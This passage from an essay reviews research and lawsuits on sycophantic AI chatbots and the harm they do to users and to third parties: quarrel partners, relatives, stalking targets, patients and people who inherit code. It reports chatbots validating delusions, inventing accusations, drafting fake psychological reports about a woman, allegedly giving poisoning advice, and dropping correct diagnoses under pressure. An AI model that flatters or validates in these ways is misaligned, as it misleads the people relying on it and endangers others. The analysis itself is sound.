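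More surprisingly, participants reported being about as closed-minded with the passive assistant as with the flatterer, even though the passive one kept telling them the choice was theirs. Most found it insincere, and some took its silence for approval. Leaving people to make a decision on their own evidently doesn't guarantee that they think about it.

The open-mindedness scores partly record what the chatbot did. Participants rated statements about, for example, whether they had learned from challenging questions in the conversation, and the researchers had told only the neutral chatbot to challenge them. No group thought about the dilemmas without a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether sycophancy made people less open-minded or the neutral conversation made them more so. Ryu and colleagues describe a trade-off between confidence and competence, but they did not measure competence,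 which would have been difficult because the dilemmas had no right answers.

The study suggests that a sycophantic conversation can leave people surer of a choice without leading them to examine it much. Someone who would have made the same choice anyway has a weak claim under the honesty framing, but under the manipulation framing they could still object to how they reached it. A single session can't show whether a few such conversations weaken anyone's thinking for longer than an afternoon.

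### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for this kind of harm outside the laboratory. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from a week in December 2025. Because they could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. In their analogy, a doctor has the potential to disempower a patient by controlling access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but disempowerment happens only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers best.

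They also looked for signs that the potential had become actual, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
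| Actions | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes cases that began with moderate potential, so dividing it by the previous column would not show how often severe potential leads to actual disempowerment. The rates are low, but 0.018% of the 1.5 million sampled conversations is about 270. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, as the researchers suppose for illustration, 0.076% would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software development (below 1%).

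The clearest examples of users harmed without believing anything false are people who let Claude write their personal messages. In about 50 cases, users sent romantic partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many quickly regretted it. The researchers' summary, which paraphrases users, includes the phrase "it wasn't me". These users may have understood their situation perfectly well, but they sent words they would not have chosen themselves.

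It is less clear how much of this is sycophancy. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs about reality through sycophantic validation, much more often than by inventing facts. When it risked distorting value judgements or actions, it commonly gave moral verdicts, instructions or complete scripts. An assistant that orders someone to leave a partner may be telling them what they want to hear, or it may just be too directive. The study is therefore better evidence that some people let AI make their decisions than that flattery causes them to do so.

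The reported rates are probably too low, because a user who regrets something may never return to the chat to say so. The researchers found no distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since a person whose values had shifted in this way might not notice. They also warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that users of other assistants may differ.

They separately tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude draft 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, kept the 360 most likely to produce them, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model's scores to pick among the answers. This did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. The result is close to the indifference that Klenk describes, although a company that looks for the problem and publishes what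 it finds is less careless than one that doesn't.

### The user who sees through it

Some users notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments by 54,014 people on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. One startup founder tested ChatGPT with weak business ideas and found that it backed them all. Others asked a rival model the same question, pretended to be someone else, or caught ChatGPT reversing its answer when they reworded a question.

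About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 1.4% concerned addiction to it. These figures are rough because the researchers counted keywords, and people who post about a chatbot's flattery are more likely than most to have noticed it. Participants in the *Science* experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* could not tell sycophantic answers from objective ones, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust*. The two findings can both be true, because approval is much harder to recognise in measured, neutral-sounding language than in a chatbot that calls every question beautiful.

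On the hidden-influence account, someone who sees through the flattery is not a victim, because the influence is no longer hidden. On Klenk's account, the company may have been just as careless, but it hasn't manipulated anyone if its attempt had no effect. The startup founder still saw the business clearly and could still judge it. The founder didn't get useful criticism, which is a reason to complain about the product but not much of an injury.

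Another Reddit user had a stronger complaint. This person had health anxiety and asked ChatGPT for figures on illnesses, despite knowing that asking would make it worse. ChatGPT supplied the figures without question and offered more. The user understood what was happening but stayed stuck in the cycle. Seeing through an agreeable assistant protects people from believing it, but doesn't give them the resistance they hoped for. They can be harmed without being deceived, and they would learn nothing new from a warning label.

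Eisikovits and Turner describe a smaller harm. People who suspect flattery never quite know whether their ideas are any good, and the doubt spoils the conversation. A user who has learned to ignore an assistant's praise will also ignore praise that is deserved.

### Adults who choose validation

The main objection to treating any of these users as harmed is that adults may choose validation. People call a friend who will take their side without thinking of that friend as a manipulator. One of Ryu and colleagues' participants said that when your mind is already made up, a comforting rationalisation makes it feel lighter. The Reddit researchers found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation from AI, and they suggest that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others,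 and that this need not disempower them. Buss goes further, arguing that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since some of it is benign and romance may even require it. A company that withholds comfort from users for their own good could also be accused of disregarding their autonomy.

One reply is that people consent to specific things. A user who asks for a pep talk can't complain about getting one, but if they ask whether a plan is sound, a pep talk isn't what they asked for, even if they generally like pep talks. Consent also requires some idea of what is being offered, which participants in the *Science* experiments apparently lacked. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent to treatment. By the same reasoning, a preference for a flattering assistant is weak evidence of consent if the user formed it while mistaking flattery for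 objectivity.

Users' ratings also suggest that they don't always endorse their choices later. In Claude's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that users had acted against their own values, but above average where users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed. People seem to enjoy the influence until they can see how it harmed them. But the ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer. Sharma and colleagues allow that the pattern could also reflect a robust wish to defer.

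People who most want validation may also be the least able to judge what it does to them. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Both potential and actual disempowerment were more common among vulnerable users. Many of the public comments collected in *Can’t help falling in love… with a bot?* express a related worry about AI companions. One commenter contrasts these companions with a good therapist, who helps people challenge their limitations safely instead of just keeping them comfortable.

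Noggle points out that claiming manipulation has undermined people's choices can become a way of overriding those choices, especially when the people have less power. A lonely person who turns to a chatbot for comfort may have correctly judged that no better comfort is available. Their vulnerability is a reason to check that they know what they are getting, but it does not show that they chose badly.

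Validation can even support autonomy. Noggle considers a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Influencing her to stay away might support her own decision, though it would be better to do so without manipulation, perhaps by reminding her why she left. Her case differs from that of someone who is still deciding. Ryu and colleagues' participants drew a similar distinction, wanting validation when they were certain and challenge when they were not. The consent objection is therefore strongest for users who have made a decision and knowingly ask for encouragement, and much weaker for the woman with the job offer, who was still deciding and thought she was getting an opinion.

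## People on the other side of the user's quarrels and delusions

Users can't accept the risks of flattery on other people's behalf. The woman with the job offer had an ageing father. If the assistant's praise stopped her from thinking about what he would need, it harmed him too, though he never saw the conversation. An assistant can also harm a friend she has quarrelled with by persuading her that she has nothing to apologise for. These harms are usually modest, but three lawsuits against OpenAI allege that someone else's conversations with ChatGPT contributed to a killing, a stalking campaign and a poisoning.

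### Ordinary quarrels

The best evidence on everyday cases comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Myra Cheng and five colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first gave 11 leading models three sets of prompts about things users had done or planned to do, and measured what share of the models' clear verdicts approved of the user's action.

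- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' rate of endorsement was 48% higher than that of human advisers, who endorsed the action 39% of the time.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The researchers had picked posts where the forum's readers ruled against the poster, so the human rate was zero.
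- On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure seems to be an average of percentage-point gaps, because one of the reported gaps is 51% over a human rate of zero, which can't be a relative increase. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate. The Reddit disputes and the dishonest acts matter most here because they usually involve someone else who could be harmed.

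Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves on one side of a dispute, not knowing that Reddit readers had judged that side to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or disapproving. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

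| What participants did | Number of people | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a dispute and read a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined a dispute and read a reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Discussed a real conflict in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got disapproving ones. Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things, or changing one's own behaviour. The effect was smallest for real conflicts, at about half a point on a seven-point scale for repair, but it appeared after a single conversation.

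Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these two results. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would therefore probably do little for the person they have fallen out with. In the first and third experiments, participants trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. They may therefore consult the same model the next time they quarrel with that person.

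That person suffers much of the harm when an apology never comes, but the experiments measured what participants believed and intended, not what the other person lost. Their closest measure of behaviour was an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of the participants who received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic ones. If the same gap held in daily life, one person in four would miss an apology or admission of fault that a more critical assistant would have prompted.

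The real gap could be smaller. Some of it may exist because criticism prompted apologies rather than because flattery prevented them, and the experiments had no neutral group to separate the two effects. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. Cheng and colleagues also limited the live chats to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants, so it is hard to guess whether flattery affects a divorce more or less than a quarrel between flatmates.

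No one had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. Some participants may have been right, and the other person may have owed them the apology. An assistant that always urged users to make peace would fail someone whose partner mistreats them. Although the absent person can't reasonably demand that the assistant take their side, they can demand that it not decide against them after hearing only one account, or at least that it make clear how little it has heard.

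Another test, by some of the same researchers, avoids having to decide who was right. They described the same dispute from each party's point of view and asked models for a verdict on both versions. The models often told both parties that they were in the right. Both verdicts may occasionally be fair, since some quarrels are nobody's fault. But if the verdict regularly favours whoever is asking, the user can't learn anything from it about the other person's conduct. If both parties consult such an assistant, each is flattered in their own conversation and absent from the other's, and both may then wait for the other to apologise when neither intends to.

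Suppose a man skips his sister's wedding for a work trip he could have postponed, and an assistant tells him that he set a healthy boundary. On the honesty framing, he now wrongly believes he did nothing to hurt her. On the manipulation framing, the praise stopped him from thinking about her side of it. The *Science* experiments also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which fits this second description. The sister has no false belief and nobody has interfered with her reasoning, so she is part of each framing only as a way to explain what her brother got wrong.

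The sister has still been hurt, and she has a complaint against her brother regardless of what the assistant told him. Her complaint against the company behind the assistant is weaker, because he might never have apologised anyway. That complaint would be stronger if the assistant had talked him out of an apology he was about to make.

### The Adams and Soelberg lawsuits

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT. In videos he posted on YouTube, the chatbot tells him he isn't mentally ill, agrees that people are conspiring against him and says he has a divine purpose, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

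Soelberg noticed that a printer in the home office of his mother, Adams, blinked when he walked past. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT called the printer a surveillance device and told him that Adams was either knowingly protecting it or acting under some kind of programming (Hawkinson, 2025, *ChatGPT and AI accused of role in murder in first-of-its-kind suit*). When he wrote that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, ChatGPT allegedly treated this as part of a wider assassination attempt.

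In December, her estate and his estate sued OpenAI separately over these conversations.

| | Adams's estate | Soelberg's estate |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 11 December 2025, in a California state court | 29 December 2025, in a federal court in California |
| Death at the centre of the case | The killing of Adams | Soelberg's suicide |
| Main victim | A woman who never used ChatGPT | The user |
| What ChatGPT allegedly did to the victim | Convinced her son that she was an enemy | Built up his delusions and assured him that he wasn't crazy |
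| How the lawyers describe Soelberg | An unstable man whom ChatGPT directed at his mother | A vulnerable man whom ChatGPT convinced that his mother wanted to kill him |

The legal claims are otherwise nearly identical. Both estates argue that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. Soelberg's estate also counts his mother among the victims and claims, according to Legal Newsline, that neither of them would have died without his "relationship" with ChatGPT.

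OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and didn't address the merits of the claims by Adams's estate. It pointed to its work on recognising distress, calming conversations and guiding people towards real-world support. These measures are for the user. They might have protected Adams indirectly, by getting her son to a doctor, but none would have alerted her to the danger she was in.

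OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit because the state case covered the same events. It also argued that the two suits were an attempt to recover damages twice, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether the model caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and violence towards others isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging delusions and self-harm.

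Seeborg made a similar point about warnings, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports. A duty to warn depends on what a company knew or should have known, and the risk that a user will hurt himself may differ from the risk that he will hurt his mother. A company might test carefully for replies that encourage suicide but never check its model's replies about users' relatives. The ruling allowed both cases to continue without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

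Soelberg can be a victim even though he killed someone. If a pharmacist carelessly gives a driver sleeping pills instead of allergy tablets and the driver hits a pedestrian, the pharmacist has injured both of them. Whether the driver also wronged the pedestrian depends on what the driver did after starting to feel drowsy. If Soelberg sincerely believed that his mother was trying to kill him, he was less to blame than someone who kills for money, and his complaint against whoever strengthened that belief is more serious. Adams's complaint is the same however much he was to blame. How a court would divide responsibility between Soelberg and OpenAI is a separate question.

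Both estates also face the same doubt about causation. Lawyers for Soelberg's estate write that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world, and a paranoid man who lived with his mother might have come to suspect her without any chatbot. Collins and colleagues report that the publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. Adams's estate says OpenAI refused to hand over the full chat history, and Soelberg's lawyers have also sought the conversations from his last days. Those records could show ChatGPT encouraging him, trying to calm him, or discussing something else.

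Both framings describe what allegedly happened to Soelberg. ChatGPT gave him a false picture of his mother and weakened his ability to judge whom he could trust. Adams was in a different position because, according to her estate's complaint, she "had no ability to protect herself from a danger she could not see". That claim is about being exposed to danger, so it is closer to a complaint about a car with faulty brakes than to one about a lie. The danger to her would be the same whether it came from invented evidence, praise for her son's vigilance or a selection of true facts.

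Whether the user was misinformed or manipulated still matters to the Adams estate's case, because either could explain how a chatbot's conversations with her son led to her death. If the conversations changed neither what he believed nor how he reasoned, they probably did not contribute to it. Her estate therefore has to prove much of what his estate has to prove about the harm to him, even though he killed her.

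### *Doe v. OpenAI*

Adams apparently knew nothing about what ChatGPT was telling her son, but a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says she knew what was happening and told the company. Her lawyers at Edelson PC filed her *Complaint* (2026) in San Francisco on 9 April. She doesn't have the user's chat logs, so her account relies on the documents and emails he sent her and on how his behaviour changed.

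The user was Doe's former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After using GPT-4o heavily for months, he became convinced that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. When nobody in medicine took it seriously, ChatGPT allegedly told him that powerful forces were watching him. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He replied that it had scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

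His email also says that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but began agreeing with him after thousands of hours of consistent input. He took this as recognition of his evidence, but the model could equally have agreed because he persisted. The email is the only evidence of this change, and its author may have been delusional.

Doe alleges that ChatGPT also wrote dozens of psychological reports about her based on his account. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Others described her attempts to get him help as covert abuse, and several claimed to use a clinical citation style that doesn't exist. He sent reports to her relatives, friends, colleagues and clients.

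According to Edelson PC, OpenAI had several warnings:

- On 28 August 2025 it deactivated his account for activity that it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day, then restored the account the next day and apologised.
- Soon afterwards he emailed OpenAI to complain about his subscription and included a link to a report that identified Doe by her full name.
- On 13 November Doe wrote to the company. She named him as her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. A reply the next day called her message "extremely serious and troubling", and she heard nothing more.

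Death threats followed. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. He was unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April a court ordered his release because the state had failed to move him to a mental health facility in time. Doe sued the next day.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuit and had blocked the relevant accounts, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. It agreed to keep the ex-partner off ChatGPT but rejected Doe's other immediate requests, such as notifying her if he tried to return. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports OpenAI's position that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of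 the situation. This is hard to reconcile with Doe's account of November, unless "the situation" means his imminent release. The order addressed her safety while the case continues and did not establish that OpenAI had harmed her.

Doe's allegations describe two ways a sycophantic assistant can hurt someone outside the conversation. The first is by affecting what the user believes, as in the Adams case. She alleges that ChatGPT agreed that the user was sane and that she was the abuser, and that he became more certain and more threatening. The second is through the documents the assistant writes. Even if the user had believed none of the reports and only wanted to humiliate Doe, her clients would still have received official-looking assessments of her character. Similarly, the heater company's board could have relied on an endorsement that the manager never believed.

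The honesty framing covers the documents fairly well. A friend or client who believed one of the reports would hold a false belief because of ChatGPT without ever having used it. Doe knows the reports are false, so she isn't misinformed, but she is harmed when others believe them. Defamation law protects against this kind of harm, and the usual victim is the person a false statement is about, not the person who hears it. So the honesty framing can include third parties if it is extended beyond the original user. The manipulation framing fits Doe's case less well, because the assistant influenced her former boyfriend, and he was the one who put her under great pressure.

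The difference affects which remedies would help. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* lists the court orders Doe wants. One would stop ChatGPT from validating delusional beliefs, which would protect her by changing what such a user thinks. Another would protect her whatever the user thinks, by stopping ChatGPT from producing clinical-style analyses of identifiable people. Neither would have replaced a proper response to her letter in November. By then she had given OpenAI her former boyfriend's name and email address and told it that she was his target, so both the user and the person at risk were identified.

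### The North Carolina lawsuit

On 5 November 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife try to murder him. He says he became violently ill for about three days in July 2025, after his drinks began to taste bitter. About two months later he found a handwritten note that listed a toxic plant and several medications, with a reminder to clear "all convos" and log out of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him*.

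Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in October 2025. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* reports that they dropped the case the following April for lack of evidence. No court has found that she poisoned him, so the allegations against OpenAI rest on an unproved crime. OpenAI said that it had banned her from ChatGPT and given information to law enforcement, and that safety is a top priority.

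Gates alleges that ChatGPT praised his wife as "sharp" and "brilliant", affirmed her fears about him and invented new ones. *ChatGPT Murder Plot* (Berg, 2026) describes her alleged delusions as a belief that Gates was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce. Gates also alleges that ChatGPT told her how to poison him and how to hide it.

As in the Winters case, only the praise and validation are sycophancy. If the instructions caused most of the harm, making ChatGPT less agreeable would not have protected Gates much. But if his wife would never have looked for instructions without months of validation, the flattery mattered a great deal, even though it was less shocking than the instructions.

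Gates said through his lawyers that his wife "didn't fit the mold of a 'vulnerable' user" but was vulnerable nonetheless, and that after reading her chat logs he concluded, "She didn't act alone." This account helps his case against OpenAI, which is stronger if ChatGPT changed her, but he may also sincerely believe it. The *Science* experiments give it some support, since sycophancy affected ordinary people in them and not only those in a crisis. However, withholding an apology is far less serious than poisoning a husband, and no experiment has shown that flattery leads people from one to the other.

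An assistant may not know whether a user's fears about her husband are justified. Some users who say their husband is abusive are right, and contradicting them could put them in danger. An assistant can take a fear seriously and direct the user to people who can help without declaring the husband guilty or adding accusations of its own. Gates alleges that ChatGPT did add accusations. If it did, his wife was misinformed, and both framings can describe what happened to her.

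If she had already made up her mind and used ChatGPT only to look up poisons, neither framing would apply, because the answers would have been accurate and her reasoning her own. Gates would have been just as ill, but his complaint would be that a company supplied dangerous information, which has little to do with sycophancy.

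## People affected by decisions in medicine, software and business

Unlike the people in those disputes, patients and customers often don't know the user personally, but they depend on the judgement of professionals, who now consult AI assistants too. In the usual sequence, a professional forms a view and puts it to the assistant, the assistant agrees, the professional acts, and the consequences fall on someone else.

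A professional who relies on an assistant's approval may lose nothing if the decision turns out to be wrong. A doctor who misses a diagnosis may never hear about it if the patient goes elsewhere, and a programmer may have changed jobs before a fault appears. Someone deciding about their own savings has a stronger reason to check whether the assistant's approval was justified.

Many professionals use AI to check their own work. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that they typically worked out their own diagnosis first and then used a language model to verify or challenge it. "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded," one of them said. Making the diagnosis first protects the trainee's reasoning, but it may bias the model's answer, because a doctor who asks a model to check a diagnosis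 usually has to state it.

Agreement is only useful if the assistant would have objected to a mistake. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is right in 70 cases out of 100. A colleague who agrees with 90% of the right diagnoses and 30% of the wrong ones will agree 72 times, and the doctor will be right in 63 of those 72 cases, or 87.5%. If an assistant agrees with every diagnosis, the doctor is right in only 70% of the cases where it agrees. A doctor who trusts the assistant's agreement as much as the colleague's will be too sure of the diagnosis, and may skip a test that would have shown it was wrong.

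### Doctors and patients

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much a doctor's opinion changes a model's. They used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, and ran each case 20 times. They first gave the model the case alone and had it list possible diagnoses and next steps. They then gave it the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. In one version, the clinician was an expert whose list included the correct diagnosis. In another, the clinician had missed it and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous.

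After reading the mistaken reasoning, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and 14 of the 21 configurations did significantly worse. Results varied widely around the averages. The last column below counts the steps, rated by clinicians as potentially fatal, that the model repeated at least once in 20 runs.

| Model | Change in how often it listed the correct diagnosis | Potentially fatal steps it repeated |
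|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | −10.4 points | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting | Between −1.7 and −4.4 points | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting | +0.2 points | 11.1% |

Without extra reasoning, GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs on its own and in 65.1% after reading the mistaken reasoning. In 1,000 such cases, about 104 patients would miss a correction the software could have offered. Journal cases are unusually hard, so the loss in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

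Expert reasoning helped every model, by 20.4 points on average. Some of that gain probably came from models simply repeating the answer, since the expert's list contained it.

Lopez and colleagues also had the clinician argue with the model. When GPT-4o was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it always switched. When GPT-4o was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched 97% of the time, so the doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with extra reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction only about a quarter of the time.

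A stubborn assistant can also harm patients. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians occasionally dropped a correct first diagnosis for a wrong suggestion from the AI. Patients are best served by a model that yields to good arguments but not bad ones, which is harder to build than one that yields less.

Much of this behaviour does not look like flattery. Lopez and colleagues use the term "content steering" for cases in which a model adopts a clinician's suggestions and presents them as its own analysis. The doctor may then be wrong about the illness and also believe that the model reached the same conclusion independently, which makes the error harder to correct.

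On the honesty framing, the patient is therefore injured as a result of the doctor's false belief. The doctor may also pass the belief on. If the doctor says that an AI system independently reached the same conclusion, the patient may consent to an operation partly for that reason. The patient is then misinformed too, without having used the assistant.

The manipulation framing works less well here. If manipulation is hidden influence, the doctor may count as a victim, because content steering is hard to notice. But on most other accounts, a doctor who read the model's answer critically, compared it with the notes and reached a considered decision has reasoned freely, because only the information was bad. On those accounts nobody was manipulated, although the patient gets the same wrong treatment.

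Models also give extra weight to opinions attributed to specialists. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five models 200 cases in dental and jaw radiology, with their reasoning modes switched off. The models were right 58.8% of the time when the question contained no hint. When the question included a specialist's opinion that the case was consistent with a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell to 35.5%. Gemini 3 lost 32.5 percentage points and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.5. The models' stated confidence fell less than their accuracy, from 89.6% to 76.7%. It was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a doctor could not have used it to spot the errors.

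Some of this may be reasonable deference, since a specialist's opinion is evidence that a junior doctor would be foolish to ignore. The specialist in this test was wrong every time, which penalizes a model that has learned that specialists are usually right. Results also depend heavily on the method. Geduk and colleagues cite a study of five leading models that found sycophancy in only 7.1% of cases, with the highest rates for users who seemed vulnerable, such as medical students.

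*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports a result that deference can't explain. The study used 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, and the models could match the names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs. Such a request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is acetaminophen.

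GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B complied with 47, and Llama3-70B refused the most, but still only 21. The person making such a request may be a patient, but could also be a clinic employee drafting a leaflet, whose readers would then be third parties.

The remedies were fairly simple. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained why. After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o-mini refused all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. The trained model complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests, though it explained its refusals. Patients depend on others to add these protections and usually can't tell whether anyone has.

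Newer models seem to resist crude falsehoods better than older ones, though the two have been tested differently. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), when a patient insisted on a made-up disease, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted that diagnosis in only 2.8% of conversations. But it changed its leading diagnosis in 24% of them, usually to some other disease, so a model that rejects a false belief can still abandon the right answer under pressure.

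Lopez and colleagues found that doctors can reduce the problem by admitting doubt. When a statement that the clinician was not confident was added, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash recovered the correct diagnoses they had lost to mistaken reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered most of them. The models also still benefited from expert reasoning. But doctors who are confidently wrong are unlikely to add such a statement, and their patients need the protection most.

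Patients would not necessarily be safer if doctors stopped using AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, diagnostic accuracy was 85% when an AI system gave its opinion first, 82% when it went second and 75% with conventional resources. The system assessed each case separately before combining its view with the clinician's. This probably matters, because when Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o on data from the trial, the proportion of its lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once it had seen the clinician's reasoning.

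These studies did not observe harm to patients. That harm is inferred from their findings that models repeat clinicians' mistakes and that clinicians sometimes follow a model's mistakes. The studies also did not isolate whether a doctor becomes more confident when an assistant agrees. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle suggests that people in general do, but it did not involve medical diagnosis.

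### Developers and the people who inherit their code

A programmer's mistake can take years to hurt anyone. Suppose a developer tells an assistant that no two patients at a clinic share a name and date of birth. The assistant accepts this and writes code that matches records on those two fields. The code passes every test. Three years later the clinic registers a second Maria Garcia with the same date of birth, and a nurse reads the wrong list of allergies.

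*Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) defines this kind of problem formally. A coding task depends on premises, which are all the background information the user supplies. If one of them is faulty, the assistant can't write valid code that does what the user originally wanted. A good assistant would question the faulty premise before starting.

Developers may also ask an assistant to approve code they have written. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026) tested two open-source models on code smells. These are signs of poor design, such as an overlong function, that make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The models judged each piece of code twice, first after a neutral request and then after a misleading one, such as a developer's claim to be "100% confident" that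 the code was clean.

In the worst conditions, the models changed their verdict 72% of the time and agreed with the misleading claim more than 90% of the time. Each misleading request also asked for the verdict "none", so the models may have been following an instruction rather than yielding to the developer's confidence. Either way, the person who maintains the code gets the same false approval. Fahad and colleagues also tried prompts that made the models treat the developer's comment as unverified and list evidence from the code before giving a verdict. At best, these prompts cut verdict changes to 12% and agreement with the misleading claim to 21%.

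An assistant can also do damage by agreeing that sound code needs more work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examines requests for AI coding agents to refactor software, or tidy its structure without changing what it does. None of the agents declined at first. Even the most restrained agent changed about eight times as much code as the project originally contained before it stopped, and the worst changed more than 30 times as much. GPT-5.4 removed up to 13 of its own earlier additions per project.

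The paper treats this over-compliance as sycophancy, although it is closer to obedience than to praise. It also points out that people can forget a misleading sentence, but someone has to review and maintain an unnecessary edit. Reviewers catch fewer problems as changes get larger, and each change may introduce a fault into code that had none. Colleagues are therefore harmed first, because they lose time, while customers and the public are harmed only if a fault gets past everyone else.

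*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novice programmers who tried to fix deliberate errors in machine-learning code with help from an AI tutor. In the highly sycophantic version, a separate AI system inferred each person's misconceptions, and the tutor was instructed to affirm them and never hint at a better answer. The paper concludes that sycophantic models mislead novices. This supports the idea that a flattering answer can give a programmer a false belief, but few products would carry such instructions, and nobody depended on the novices' code. The harm to the second Maria Garcia is therefore an inference from tests of models and students.

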